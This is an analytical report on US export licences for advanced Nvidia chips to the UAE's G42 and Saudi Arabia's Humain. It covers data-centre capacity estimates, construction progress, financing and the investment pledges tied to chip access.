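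By 10 October the Bureau of Industry and Security had approved several billion dollars' worth of Nvidia chips for projects in the UAE, all of them for American companies. Bloomberg's sources named only Oracle. The UAE had reportedly agreed to match the value of the chips dollar for dollar with investment in the United States, and the approvals came after it had made concrete plans to invest there.

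These licences probably overlap with the ones Microsoft disclosed three weeks later. Microsoft said its approval came in September and that it was the first company to receive such licences for the UAE under Trump. Bloomberg also described the licences it reported as the first of Trump's term, and said its list of recipients was incomplete. Adding the two announcements together could therefore count the same chips twice.

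G42 received nothing in this round. A spokesperson told Semafor that the company had the security measures needed to both house and own the most advanced chips. Semafor saw this as a problem for G42, which had few improvements left to offer because its measures already met industry standards. Sheikh Tahnoon and G42's executives had travelled to Washington repeatedly that year to see Lutnick and others. Rachel Ziemba, a risk analyst in New York, suggested that the delay arose because the administration had too few people free to deal with the matter.

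Semafor also wrote that G42 had obtained licences under Biden to buy Nvidia chips, but gave no quantity. If that is right, the November 2025 approval was G42's first large one, but not its first.

That approval came on 19 November, according to Pietsch's *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* (2025). It covered both G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain. The US Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* allowed each company to buy "the equivalent of up to 35,000" GB300s. This figure is a ceiling, not a guarantee of delivery, and "the equivalent of" presumably lets the companies buy other chips with the same total computing power. The department made the approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which the Bureau of Industry and Security was still discussing with both companies on the day of the announcement.

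Officials gave the two companies the same amount, although only the UAE's national champion had a reported annual quota. The equal amounts look more like a cautious first instalment for each country than the start of the schedule in the May reports.

The American attitude to G42 had changed by February 2026. That month Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, spoke to Congress about monitoring clusters in the UAE "used and owned by G42", according to The National's *UAE receives first shipment of Nvidia's advanced AI chips* (2026). About eight months earlier Lutnick had insisted on American operators, but Helberg accepted G42 as both owner and user, provided that the Americans could see what happened on the machines.

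The first chips arrived nearly six months after the licence and almost a year after the ceremony. On 8 May 2026 Al Otaiba announced at a technology fair in Washington that "the first batch of advanced chips have been delivered to the UAE", according to the UAE Embassy's *Ambassador Al Otaiba Delivers Remarks at SCSP AI+ Expo on UAE-US AI* (2026). He said more were on the way but gave no number. The South China Morning Post identified the chips as Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra, the generation that includes the GB300, and Just Security named G42 as the recipient.

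Microsoft had already built up a stock of advanced Nvidia chips in the UAE under its Biden-era licences, including H100s and H200s, so the chips arriving in May 2026 were not the first to reach the country, despite The National's headline. The change was that an Emirati company was now receiving Nvidia's latest chips under the Trump agreement.

Two months later, a new US rule let G42 import chips without a licence until April 2027, so the ceiling of 35,000 no longer applied. The UAE Embassy's overview, *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*, covers the July rule but still mentions only the first batch and further shipments to come, without quantities.

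### How far 35,000 chips go

G42 had sought 100,000 chips a year, so its licence covered 35 percent of one year's request. Under the reported agreement, which was supposed to begin in 2025, G42 would have been entitled to 200,000 chips by the end of 2026. The licence covered little more than a sixth of that total.

A comparison with the buildings requires an estimate of how much power each chip needs. The market research firm TrendForce calculated that a GB300 server with 72 chips draws about 140 kilowatts, according to The New Arab's *'Stargate UAE' AI datacenter to begin operation in 2026*. At that rate, 200 megawatts would power roughly 1,400 servers, or about 100,000 chips. Just Security allows more power per chip, at 100 megawatts for 35,000 chips.

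| | At TrendForce's ratio | At Just Security's ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Chips that 200 megawatts can power | about 103,000 | 70,000 |
| Chips that one gigawatt can power | about 514,000 | 350,000 |
| Power that 35,000 chips need | 68 megawatts | 100 megawatts |
| Share of the first 200 megawatts | 34 percent | 50 percent |
| Share of one gigawatt | 7 percent | 10 percent |

TrendForce's ratio is probably the better one. Combined with Epoch AI's estimate of the site's computing power, it implies that each GB300 is as powerful as about 2.5 H100s. Just Security's ratio implies 3.6, which is improbably high.

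Even if G42 received every chip in its licence and put them all in the first two buildings, between half and two-thirds of the space would remain empty. At 2.5 H100s each, the 35,000 chips equal about 88,000 H100s, a little over 4 percent of the computing power Epoch AI projects for the finished one-gigawatt site. Their share of computing power is lower than their share of electricity because the later buildings would presumably hold newer, more efficient chips.

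The November licence alone did not allow enough chips to fill the first phase. Oracle could help make up the difference with its own chips under the October licences, and G42 has been free to buy more since July 2026.

By the same conversion, Microsoft's September 2025 licences cover about 7,600 GB300s, less than a quarter of G42's 35,000. The reported split required American companies to hold four-fifths of the chips in the first round, which would have been 140,000 GB300s. Microsoft's disclosed licences cover about a twentieth of that. Oracle and the unnamed companies may have received many more, since "several billion dollars" could pay for tens of thousands of chips, but an American total of 140,000 seems unlikely.

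At TrendForce's ratio, the reported quota of 500,000 chips a year would require slightly less than one gigawatt of additional power each year. Imports from 2025 through 2027 would need about 2.9 gigawatts, and imports from 2025 through 2030 would need about 5.8. The planned five-gigawatt campus therefore makes sense mainly if the agreement runs past 2027 or if later chips each draw much more power.

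Sources cited by Hawkins and colleagues claim that G42 could obtain computing power equal to 1 million to 1.5 million H100s over the life of the deal. Buying 100,000 GB300s a year for three years would provide the equivalent of only about 760,000. The sources presumably expected G42 to buy faster chips in the later years or to keep buying after 2027.

### Buildings, chips and running capacity

A data centre can be called "complete" at several stages. Builders first finish the structure and its electrical and cooling systems. Technicians then install, connect and test the chips, and may do this one hall at a time. The site has running capacity only once the machines are drawing power and doing work for users. A report that a 200-megawatt building is finished therefore gives its maximum capacity but not how much of it is in use.

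Official sources disagree about the size of the first phase. The embassy's overview page lists the first 500 megawatts for 2026, and TradeArabia's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* attributes the same figure to officials. The evidence for 200 megawatts is much stronger. The six companies used that figure when they launched Stargate UAE, Al Kaissi repeated it in October 2025, and the ambassador himself referred to "the first 200 megawatts" in a May 2026 speech. Satellite images from November 2025 showed two buildings, which Epoch AI puts at about 100 megawatts each, and no clear sign of others. It is unclear where the 500-megawatt figure comes from, and nothing at the site corresponds to it.

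Work on the two buildings went quickly. Epoch AI dates the start of land clearing to 9 June 2025, about three weeks after the presidents' ceremony. By early December, more than 5,000 workers were on the site and had poured over 100,000 cubic metres of concrete, according to The National's *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026* (2025). Khaldoon Al Mubarak, the head of Mubadala, said then that the first 200 megawatts would be "in place and ready" in the third quarter of 2026.

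*UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) reported on 8 December 2026 that the two buildings for the first 200 megawatts were complete. That was more than two months after the third quarter, Al Mubarak's date, but still in 2026, the year the partners had originally promised. It was also 18 months after the land clearing, and Iran had attacked data centres in the Gulf during that time. Just Security estimates that before the war, companies in the UAE took about 22 months on average to connect a 100-megawatt data centre. The comparison somewhat favours Stargate UAE, because a finished building may still have to wait for its connection and its chips.

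The zero for running capacity on Epoch AI's page in November 2026 reflects a forecast rather than a recent observation, because the newest satellite image there is from 16 November 2025. Epoch AI expected both buildings to be operating by 1 December 2026. It based that date on a comparison with another Khazna data centre, a 100-megawatt site in the emirate of Ajman that was over a year late. In November 2025 the Abu Dhabi buildings looked three to six months behind the one in Ajman but were progressing faster. Nagraj's report supports the forecast for the buildings themselves, and the Ajman site was also close to delivery.

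| Stage | Best evidence in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Finished buildings | Two, for 200 megawatts |
| Chips delivered | A first batch by May 2026, of unstated size, with more to follow |
| Running capacity | Forecast of 200 megawatts for December; zero on Epoch AI's page in November |

The dates for the remaining 800 megawatts of Stargate UAE are less certain. G42 said in October 2025 that it expected to complete the full gigawatt in three years, according to The National's *Stargate UAE progress* (2025), which would mean late 2028. Varghese's *New update on Stargate UAE* noted around the same time that the full timeline was still unconfirmed. Epoch AI's central estimate is earlier, January 2028, and it thinks the third quarter of 2027 would be possible if Khazna had started eight more buildings at once in December 2025 and finished each in a year and a half.

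Epoch AI based that calculation on images taken before the war. The UAE has since begun to revise the design of the whole five-gigawatt campus in response to the Iranian attacks, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). Forecasts based on a plan for eight more buildings like the first two may therefore be out of date.

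## Saudi Arabia's version of the bargain

Saudi Arabia makes the United States much the same offer as the UAE does, but it started later and has less cash to spare. Since May 2025 its national AI company, Humain, has signed agreements for gigawatts of capacity. By December 2026 Humain's first systems were running, and it was looking for outside money to build the rest.

### How Humain was set up

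PIF announced Humain on 12 May 2025, the week President Trump visited Riyadh. FTI Consulting distributed PIF's announcement, *HRH Crown Prince launches HUMAIN as global AI powerhouse* (2025), with a note mentioning the visit. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs both PIF and Humain. Humain's task was to bring together the kingdom's data-centre projects, buy the hardware, and develop and sell AI models and services.

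PIF later moved an older firm, the Saudi Company for Artificial Intelligence, into Humain. In October 2025 PIF and Aramco signed a non-binding agreement to combine their AI programmes in Humain (PIF, 2025). They closed that deal a year later, and Aramco expects to use Humain's infrastructure in its industrial operations, according to Arab News' *Aramco closes $2.6bn deal for 49% stake in Humain* (2026). Humain's chief executive, Tareq Amin, is a Jordanian-American who used to run Aramco's technology arm.

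Humain does the work that Abu Dhabi divides among G42, Khazna and MGX, so Amin can offer an American company a site, a chip order and an investment in a single negotiation. The drawback is that the site, the chips and the investment all compete for the same money.

Amin's main selling points are cheap power and plentiful land. The Saudi energy ministry has promised Humain 16 gigawatts, as Martin (2026) reported in *Saudi AI firm HUMAIN to launch giant global VC fund this year*. That is several times what Humain plans to use by 2030. Amin says computing costs customers about 30 percent less in his data centres than elsewhere, though he has a commercial interest in making that claim.

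### The main agreements

Humain announced its first deals with American chipmakers on 13 May 2025, one day after its launch. Nvidia (2025) described plans for up to 500 megawatts of data centres with "several hundred thousand" of its chips over five years, starting with 18,000 GB300s. AMD (2025), Nvidia's main American rival, said it and Humain would invest up to $10 billion in another 500 megawatts over the same period.

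Humain's plans grew in November 2025, when the crown prince visited Washington. Humain (2025) described plans to deploy up to 600,000 Nvidia chips within three years, some of them in the United States. Amazon's cloud division would install and manage up to 150,000 Nvidia chips in Riyadh. AMD (2025) announced a joint venture with Humain and Cisco to build up to one gigawatt by 2030, starting with 100 megawatts. The American video-generation company Luma AI agreed to take all of the first 100 megawatts, according to Datamation's *AMD, Cisco, and HUMAIN Launch AI Joint Venture* (2025).

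xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, was to be the largest customer. In a separate release, Humain (2025) described a framework agreement for a group of data centres, including one of more than 500 megawatts that would be xAI's first large site outside the United States. The two companies also planned to make xAI's Grok models available to government and businesses throughout Saudi Arabia. Musk said the first phase would have only 50 megawatts, according to Argaam's *xAI, NVIDIA, HUMAIN to build 500- MW data center in Saudi Arabia* (2025).

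| Partner | Largest announced plan | Latest known step |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Up to 600,000 chips in Saudi Arabia and the US | Cloud service running by September 2026; 84 megawatts more planned from late 2026 |
| AMD and Cisco | Up to 1 gigawatt by 2030 | First systems running in August 2026; up to 250 megawatts more planned from 2027 |
| Qualcomm | AI accelerators for Humain's computing service | Adobe named as first global software company to use them, around September 2026 |
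| Amazon | Up to 150,000 Nvidia chips in Riyadh | Partnership announced in November 2025 |
| xAI | A site of more than 500 megawatts | Framework agreement signed in November 2025 |

The Qualcomm arrangement is probably the most modest of these. Adobe is moving one regional task, captioning data for AI, onto Qualcomm's accelerators, according to TelecomTV's *Tareq Amin's Humain flexes its AI muscle*.

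Adding up the plans would count some chips more than once, because one announcement may describe a supplier's chips and another the customer who will use them. For example, the 18,000 GB300s that Nvidia announced in May 2025 reappeared in November as the first cluster that Humain would launch with xAI.

The plans also far exceed Humain's November 2025 export licence for the equivalent of 35,000 GB300s. Amazon's plan alone is for more than four times as many chips, although Amazon could apply for its own licences, as Microsoft did in the UAE. Humain doesn't need an export licence for chips it installs in the United States, so it could reach a large part of the 600,000 without bringing those chips to Saudi Arabia.

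### The stake in xAI

Three months after the framework agreement, Humain invested $3 billion in xAI for what Arab News' *PIF's Humain invests $3bn in Elon Musk's xAI prior to SpaceX acquisition* (2026) called a significant minority stake. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, then acquired xAI, and Humain's holding became SpaceX shares. Amin called the investment "a home run". PIF has disclosed a SpaceX stake worth $26 billion, but it is unclear how much of that came through Humain.

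The investment did well financially, but it may have given Humain little influence over AI. Humain used to own part of an AI developer and now owns a presumably much smaller share of a company that also launches rockets and satellites.

Humain's $3 billion investment in xAI also gave money to a future customer. At Amin's building costs, a shell for the 500 megawatts of computing xAI is supposed to fill would cost roughly $6 billion, about twice the investment. If xAI rents the site, some of the $3 billion could return to Humain as rent. Microsoft's 2024 investment in G42 worked similarly, except that an American company was investing in a Gulf customer.

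Humain also owns part of Luma AI. At least two of the buyers of Humain's capacity have received its money, which makes Amin's statement that all his capacity "is sold before it's deployed" weaker evidence of demand than it sounds.

Other customers have no such tie on record. Humain agreed to set aside at least 50 megawatts for the Canadian developer Cohere, according to Zawya's *Saudi Arabia's Humain, Canada's Cohere to work together on AI compute*. In October 2026 the cloud company Nebius signed up as the first customer of Humain's planned campus at Neom, the new development on the Red Sea coast, according to Arab News's *Nebius becomes Humain's first customer for AI giga campus at Neom* (2026).

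### What the two governments signed

The Saudi foreign minister, Prince Faisal bin Farhan, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio signed the Strategic Artificial Intelligence Partnership in Washington on 19 November 2025. The four-paragraph *Joint Statement* (2025) says the partnership covers the supply of advanced semiconductors, AI applications, infrastructure, "national capabilities" and "high-value investments". It draws on Saudi Arabia's "available land, energy resources, and geographic location" and on American technology.

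Exchanging land and energy for technology is thus official policy, but the statement contains no quantities, dates or security conditions. The May 2025 statements on the UAE campus were more specific.

The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) on the crown prince's visit mentions an "AI Memorandum of Understanding", which may be the same agreement under another name. The White House says the memorandum gives the kingdom access to American systems while "protecting U.S. technology from foreign influence". It was part of a package that also included a defence agreement, future deliveries of F-35 fighter jets, cooperation on nuclear energy and a Saudi promise to raise its planned US investment from $600 billion to almost $1 trillion. Outsiders can't tell how much of that investment was offered in return for chips rather than for jets or other parts of the package.

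Martin reported in September 2026 that the exact terms were still secret. Amin told him the agreement gave Humain access to all the chips it needed and that he saw no obstacles in US export controls. Amin also disclosed one of the conditions, that Humain must not let Chinese companies train frontier models on its chips. Humain can still run Chinese models whose weights are public.

### Announced capacity and running capacity

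In May 2025 Amin set a goal of 1.9 gigawatts by 2030 and 6.6 gigawatts by 2034, according to EnterpriseAM. Arab News puts the 2030 goal at three gigawatts, as Amin did in Martin's interview *The 'Switzerland' of AI* (2026). But Hancock's *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion* (2026) still gave 1.9 gigawatts that same week, and Amin said he was not currently expanding his plans. The larger number may include power for cooling, or Humain may have raised its goal without much publicity.

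All the data centres in Saudi Arabia had a combined capacity of 467 megawatts in the first quarter of 2026, up from 68 megawatts in 2021. Humain alone would have to build four times that total by 2030 to meet its lower goal of 1.9 gigawatts, and more than six times to meet its higher goal of three gigawatts.

Its running systems are much smaller. AMD (2026) announced on 31 August that its chips were "now live in Saudi Arabia" and serving customers, but gave no number of chips or megawatts. It is therefore unclear how much exists of the 100-megawatt first phase that the joint venture had planned to begin operating in 2026. The next phase, of up to 250 megawatts, should start coming online in the second half of 2027.

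The Nvidia cloud service is better documented. Middle East AI News reported that customers were already using more than 90 percent of its capacity and that Humain planned to expand it to roughly 35 megawatts by mid-2027. The Saudi Ministry of Commerce uses it for inspections, fraud detection and business registration. High use of a small cluster shows some demand, but not enough to fill gigawatts of capacity.

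In October 2026 Humain and Nvidia agreed on up to 84 more megawatts of AI capacity. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reported that 50 of these were for an unnamed American customer. Musk described a first phase of the same size for xAI, though this may be a coincidence. The remaining 34 megawatts may be the cloud expansion under a different name. EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026) put the total at about 27,000 chips, with the first arriving in late 2026 and a newer generation, Vera Rubin, following in 2027.

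Humain's original plan allotted 50 megawatts to 18,000 chips, and the October deal allots slightly more power per chip. At the original ratio, the 35,000 chips covered by the export licence need about 97 megawatts, roughly 3 percent of a three-gigawatt programme. To reach its goal, Humain will need many more American approvals, which Amin expects to get.

It also needs buildings. Humain and the Saudi developer DataVolt have begun work on the first 100 megawatts of a planned 1.5-gigawatt campus at Oxagon, Neom's industrial zone, according to MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026). Another 100-megawatt site, in Riyadh, was still out to tender in October (MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026)). If the Oxagon buildings take 18 months, as the first two in Abu Dhabi did, they will be ready in early 2028. To reach even 1.9 gigawatts by the end of 2030,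 Humain would have to complete a 100-megawatt project about every eleven weeks from now.

### Paying with capital when capital is short

PIF has about $900 billion in assets, and by April 2026 it had set aside more than $40 billion for AI ventures including Humain, according to the OECD's *HumAIn* (2026). But it has many other projects to pay for. Kurt Davis Jr, a debt and capital adviser at Alvarez & Marsal, told Hancock that PIF "has been explicit that portfolio companies must reduce their draw on the sovereign". In September 2026 PIF's managers took Humain and other companies to New York to seek foreign backing "amid cash constraints at home", according to Martin's *Saudi wealth fund takes its capital pitch to Wall Street* (2026).

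How much capital Humain needs depends mostly on who buys the chips. Amin puts the cost of a data centre at $11 million to $12 million per megawatt, or $33 billion to $36 billion for three gigawatts. At Epoch AI's costs for Stargate UAE, three gigawatts would cost $114 billion, more than three times as much, so Amin's figure evidently excludes the chips. He told Martin that when Humain builds for hyperscalers, "they purchase the GPUs".

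Amin wants Humain's shareholders to provide 30 percent of its financing and outsiders 70 percent, but says he is "not there yet". The sums with public figures are modest so far:

| Source of money | Amount | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Aramco | $2.6 billion | Cash for shares, from the state oil company |
| National Infrastructure Fund | Up to $667 million | Loans from a Saudi state fund |
| Blackstone's AirTrunk | About $3 billion | Initial investment in a joint building programme |
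| New data-centre fund | $2.5 billion | Sought from Saudi and foreign investors |
| Stock listing | No amount set | Planned for Riyadh and New York by 2029 |

The first four add up to about $8.8 billion, a quarter of the cost of three gigawatts excluding chips. More than a third of that comes from state bodies other than PIF, which reduces what PIF has to spend but not what the Saudi state does. AirTrunk's money comes from outside the Saudi state, since Blackstone and a Canadian pension fund own the company. Bloomberg's *Blackstone, Riyadh's Humain Ink $3 Billion Data Center Deal* (2025) reported Amin saying the effort would probably grow.

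The loans, which Arab News reported in *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026), suggest the order in which Humain is building. The larger one, up to $373 million, pays for substations and power lines for as much as a gigawatt of future computing, according to *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026), a post on Nexithon Technologies' company blog. The smaller one, up to $293 million, goes towards chips for about 25 megawatts. Grid connections are useful whichever company eventually supplies the chips, so they are a sensible first purchase for a builder that can't yet afford to fill its data centers.

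Humain borrows the rest. Technology companies sign contracts to rent capacity for a number of years, and banks lend against the promised income. Amin calls the contracts "bankable" and says that lenders first ask who the customer will be. Humain can therefore build only as fast as creditworthy tenants sign up. Most companies that banks would accept as tenants for hundreds of megawatts are American, which gives US firms considerable influence over what Saudi Arabia builds.

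A stock listing would bring in permanent capital, but Davis points out that in 2029 Humain would be in the middle of construction, with most of its spending still to come. Investors would have to buy shares based largely on its plans.

Despite this, Humain intends to launch a venture capital fund of $10 billion or more for AI companies around the world. Its $3 billion investment in xAI was already larger than Aramco's entire cash contribution. Such investments make some sense for a company short of money if they attract tenants and tenants attract loans. The kingdom could then use a limited amount of its own capital to raise a larger amount from others.

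Where a hyperscaler owns the chips, Humain is only a landlord, and Saudi Arabia gives up control. The less Saudi Arabia spends on its programme, the less of the computing power it owns. It can still collect rent and tax the business, but it gives up much of what it wanted the chips for.

### The Saudi and Emirati offers compared

| | UAE | Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|
| Main company | G42, under US pressure over China since 2023 | Humain, founded in May 2025 |
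| Microsoft | Invested in G42 in 2024, with a security contract | Announced a collaboration with Humain in 2026 |
| Chinese technology | G42 removed hardware and sold shares | Humain bars Chinese frontier training but runs Chinese open models |
| Export status | Licence exemption for named buyers since July 2026 | Licences case by case |
| Largest announced tenant | OpenAI, one gigawatt | xAI, 500 megawatts |
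| Newest large site | Two buildings complete, for 200 megawatts | First 100 megawatts under construction at Oxagon |
| Link between investment and AI | Reported matching of chip imports with US investment | Investment only in companies that bring computing or staff |

Humain's late start did it little harm at first, because it launched after American policy had changed. It received its chip licence six months after its launch, while G42 had waited almost two years for the same number of chips. In Al-Monitor (2025), the Gulf scholar Robert Mogielnicki said the UAE's "fast pace" made it more urgent for Saudi Arabia to show that its own plans were real.

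The UAE's earlier work seems to have helped it win the July 2026 exemption, which Saudi Arabia did not get. By then G42 had been through more than two years of Microsoft's security checks, and Humain had nothing comparable. Humain's new collaboration with Microsoft may help, but it is too recent to have produced a record. Mohammed Soliman of the consultancy McLarty Associates told Hancock that Humain's search for outside investors also has a diplomatic use, because it prepares the company for "a G42-style arrangement with Washington". If he is right, being short of money pushes Humain towards the ownership structure that American officials may prefer.

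Humain has dealt more freely with Chinese AI companies than G42 has. In September 2026 it presented an Arabic model it had commissioned from the Chinese developer MiniMax, according to TradeArabia's *HUMAIN unveils frontier Arabic language model developed by MiniMax* (2026). The commission would be easiest to reconcile with the ban on Chinese frontier training if MiniMax trained the model on its own chips.

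Humain used about 4,000 chips to create its own Arabic model, Allam. Amin justifies buying in models by pointing out that OpenAI has hundreds of thousands of chips. He is also working with Reflection AI in the United States and Mistral in France, and wants Humain to be a "Switzerland for open models". A Chinese model running in Riyadh gives its developer a customer and some influence in a market that American companies also want, but it doesn't send chips to China, which was the American fear about G42.

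Saudi Arabia's domestic market is one of its advantages. The kingdom has about three times as many people as the UAE, a large government that already buys Humain's services, and an industrial customer, Aramco, that owns nearly half of Humain. But domestic demand is still small compared with the kingdom's plans. In the October deal, for example, 50 of the 84 megawatts go to the American customer.

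Humain's investment rule is the clearest difference between the two offers. The UAE has reportedly promised matching investment, which rewards the government that grants the licences. Humain invests only in companies that agree to do some of their computing in Saudi data centres or to bring staff to the kingdom. "We don't do passive investments, that will never happen," Amin told Martin.

The rule increases the benefit to the Saudi economy from each dollar invested, but it may also narrow the choice of companies. The strongest AI developers can raise money without such conditions, so Humain's most willing partners are likely to be firms that need the cash. A young company that rents Saudi capacity with Humain's own money is a poor basis for a bank loan, and if it fails, Humain loses both its investment and its tenant.

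## What Gulf money buys

Gulf money reaches the United States in three main ways. The governments have promised large investments across the American economy, the UAE has agreed to match its chip imports with American investment, and Gulf funds buy shares in companies that develop AI. Only the matching investment has a reported link to particular chip licences. None of these gives the investor a legal right to chips or models. But the investor usually owns something valuable afterwards, so access really costs far less than the trillions of dollars in the headlines.

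| Use of capital | Who receives the money | What the investor gets |
|---|---|---|
| National pledges | Sellers of American assets and builders of American projects | The assets, and goodwill in Washington |
| Matched investment | American data centres and other projects | The assets, and a better chance of chip licences |
| Shares in AI companies | The company or an earlier shareholder | A share of future profits, usually with little say |

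### The national pledges

The UAE has pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years, and in November 2025 Saudi Arabia raised its own pledge from $600 billion to almost $1 trillion. Gulf investors choose which American companies, buildings and projects to put money into, and they own what they buy. Neither pledge is a payment to the US government. According to NDTV, the UAE had still not broken its pledge down into specific projects in October 2025, so no American firm could claim a specific sum.

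Spread evenly, the Emirati pledge comes to $140 billion a year, about three and a half times the trade between the UAE and the United States in 2025. That trade reached a record $39 billion, according to the UAE Embassy's *UAE, US Deepen Investment in Key Sectors, Building on Foundational Partnership* (2026). MGX plans to invest up to $10 billion a year, as 卜 reported in *阿布扎比MGX募资500亿美元，加码AI基础设施投资*. Even if all of it went to the United States, it would cover only 7 percent of the annual pledge. Saudi Arabia's pledge is larger than the total assets of PIF, which is short of cash, so the kingdom can hardly meet it without also counting spending by many other Saudi companies.

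On 5 June 2026 Khaldoon Al Mubarak, representing the UAE, met Lutnick to review the first year. According to their progress report, the UAE was "significantly ahead" of its first-year targets and was supporting hundreds of thousands of American jobs, but the embassy's account of the meeting gives neither the targets nor a spending total. Ambassador Al Otaiba repeated the claim in October 2026 without being more specific, according to EconoTimes' *UAE Says $1.4 Trillion U.S. Investment Plan Is Ahead* (2026). Outsiders can learn very little from the claim without seeing the targets, since the two governments may have planned for a slow start.

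In November 2026, the UAE highlighted a larger figure, $1 trillion in US investments, at a forum in New York (Fitzgerald, *UAE highlights $1tn in US investments during Abu Dhabi Investment Forum*, 2026). If this measured progress on the pledge, the UAE would have completed 71 percent of a ten-year programme in about eighteen months. It is far more likely to be the value of all Emirati investments in the country, much of which predates the pledge.

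It is harder to tell how much of the pledged money is new. The embassy's list of achievements includes Emirates Global Aluminium's plan for a smelter in Oklahoma, the first new one in the United States in nearly half a century. That looks like a project the UAE might not have chosen without the pledge. The list also includes investments by Abu Dhabi's sovereign funds in American property, aviation and financial services, which such funds make anyway. In January 2025, two months before the UAE announced its $1.4 trillion pledge, OpenAI named MGX as one of four initial equity investors in Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre programme in the United States.

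Gross investment also differs from net investment. If a fund sells $5 billion of American shares and buys a $5 billion data centre, it can report $5 billion of new investment, although its total American holdings have not grown. This may be happening, as in late May 2026 Wallstreetcn, the Chinese financial site that published 卜's report, carried a story about an Abu Dhabi sovereign fund selling billions of dollars of American shares.

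The pledges may have bought the UAE quicker permission to invest in the US, a more modest gain than chips. On 8 May 2025 the US Treasury announced a fast-track pilot programme for foreign investors whose purchases need a national security review. The UAE had reportedly long lobbied for faster reviews, according to the Senate Banking Democrats. Shorter delays are worth money to a country whose funds make many American purchases.

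### Investment matched to chip licences

In the campus agreement, the UAE made a narrower promise to invest in, build or finance American data centres at least as large and as powerful as those in the UAE, the White House said in May 2025. In *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership*, Al Otaiba (2025) referred to "dual investments" in the Abu Dhabi campus and in American digital infrastructure.

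By the time the first licences came in October 2025, officials were describing the promise as a dollar-for-dollar match for chip shipments. This could differ from the earlier version by billions of dollars, because a data centre costs more than the chips inside it.

The first two buildings of Stargate UAE, with 200 megawatts of capacity, are estimated to cost $7.6 billion. Tareq Amin of Humain says a data centre without chips costs $11 million to $12 million per megawatt. At that rate, the buildings would account for roughly $2.3 billion, and the remaining $5.3 billion would be mostly chips. This split is rough because it applies a Saudi builder's costs to an Emirati site.

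| | If the UAE matches the chips | If the UAE matches the whole site |
|---|---|---|
| Site in Abu Dhabi | $7.6 billion | $7.6 billion |
| Investment in the United States | About $5.3 billion | $7.6 billion |
| Total capital | About $12.9 billion | $15.2 billion |

Matching therefore raises the capital needed by 70 to 100 percent. Building the equivalent of the full five-gigawatt campus in the United States would cost about $190 billion at the same price per megawatt, or 14 percent of the $1.4 trillion pledge. The UAE could presumably count that money towards both the matching commitment and the pledge.

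Doubling the capital does not double the cost, though, because the UAE would own a data centre in America as well as one in Abu Dhabi. A fee of $7.6 billion would be gone on the day the UAE paid it. An investment of $7.6 billion costs only the difference between what it earns and what the same money would have earned elsewhere at similar risk. Suppose that Abu Dhabi's funds could get 10 percent a year from their next-best investment:

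| Annual return on the American site | Yearly cost of the match |
|---|---|
| 12 percent | None; a gain of $152 million |
| 10 percent | Zero |
| 8 percent | $152 million |
| 5 percent | $380 million |

At an 8 percent return, the requirement to buy American data centres costs the UAE about 2 percent of the price of the Abu Dhabi site each year. It costs nothing if the UAE would have bought them anyway.

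The main burdens of matching are harder to show in a table. A country with little spare cash has to drop other projects to finance the matching investment, which is one reason a matching requirement would suit the UAE better than Saudi Arabia. Matching also concentrates risk, because the Abu Dhabi site and its American counterpart will both lose value if demand for AI computing falls. The American site is also subject to US courts and sanctions, so the UAE would have more to lose in a dispute with the US government.

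The October 2025 licences went to American companies such as Oracle, even though the UAE promised the matching investment. For that first batch, Abu Dhabi was committing capital so that other companies could install their own chips on its territory. It would get rent, jobs and a faster start to the campus, but it would not own the chips.

Washington approved chips in instalments to enforce the match. For the October licences it accepted plans instead of completed projects, and the official who described them did not disclose the value of the chips or the investment. Later permits were to depend partly on how the plans developed. The UAE could have taken the first chips and then delayed its spending, but that would have put the next batch at risk.

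It is also unclear which purchases count toward the UAE's promise. *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* (Varghese, 2026) reports that MGX and its partners have bought Aligned Data Centers, an American developer, and committed another $5 billion to expanding it. The $5 billion pays for new data centres, but the purchase only changed who owns existing ones. If American officials count the purchase too, the UAE can meet a large part of its promise without adding computing power to the United States.

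### A draft rule for other large buyers

In March 2026 the Trump administration considered asking other countries for something similar. A Commerce Department draft would have required American permission for nearly all AI chip exports worldwide, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026). Alper and Nellis reported in Reuters on 5 March that the conditions would grow with the size of the order.

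| Size of the installation | Condition in the draft |
|---|---|
| Under 1,000 chips | Possible exemption if the exporter monitored the chips and the buyer used software to stop them from being linked into a cluster |
| Up to 100,000 | Assurances from the buyer's government to the US government |
| Up to 200,000 | Possible visits by US export control officials |
| 200,000 or more | Investment in American AI data centres, or security guarantees |

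Based on TrendForce's estimate of a GB300's power needs, 200,000 of them would use almost 400 megawatts, twice the capacity of the finished part of the Abu Dhabi campus. G42's November 2025 licence for 35,000 chips would have fallen well below the investment threshold. The demand for money was thus aimed at a few national-scale projects, and because it was worded with an "or", a close ally might have been able to offer security guarantees instead.

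The Commerce Department confirmed that it was discussing new rules. It wrote that it had "successfully advanced exports through our historic Middle East agreements" and was considering how to formalise that approach. Saif Khan, a former Biden official at the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, saw some merit in the draft because it could reduce diversion to China. But he thought that licence requirements covering the whole world suggested the administration wanted leverage over allies more than it wanted security.

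The department withdrew the draft on 13 March, eight days after the Reuters story. An official said only that the discussions had been preliminary, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026).

The withdrawal probably both helped and hurt the Gulf. A general rule would have turned the UAE's special offer into a standard requirement that other rich countries could also meet. But buyers would also have known in advance what the United States expected of them. Without the rule, no published formula links a given investment to a given number of chips, and officials can ask each country for as much as they think it will agree to invest.

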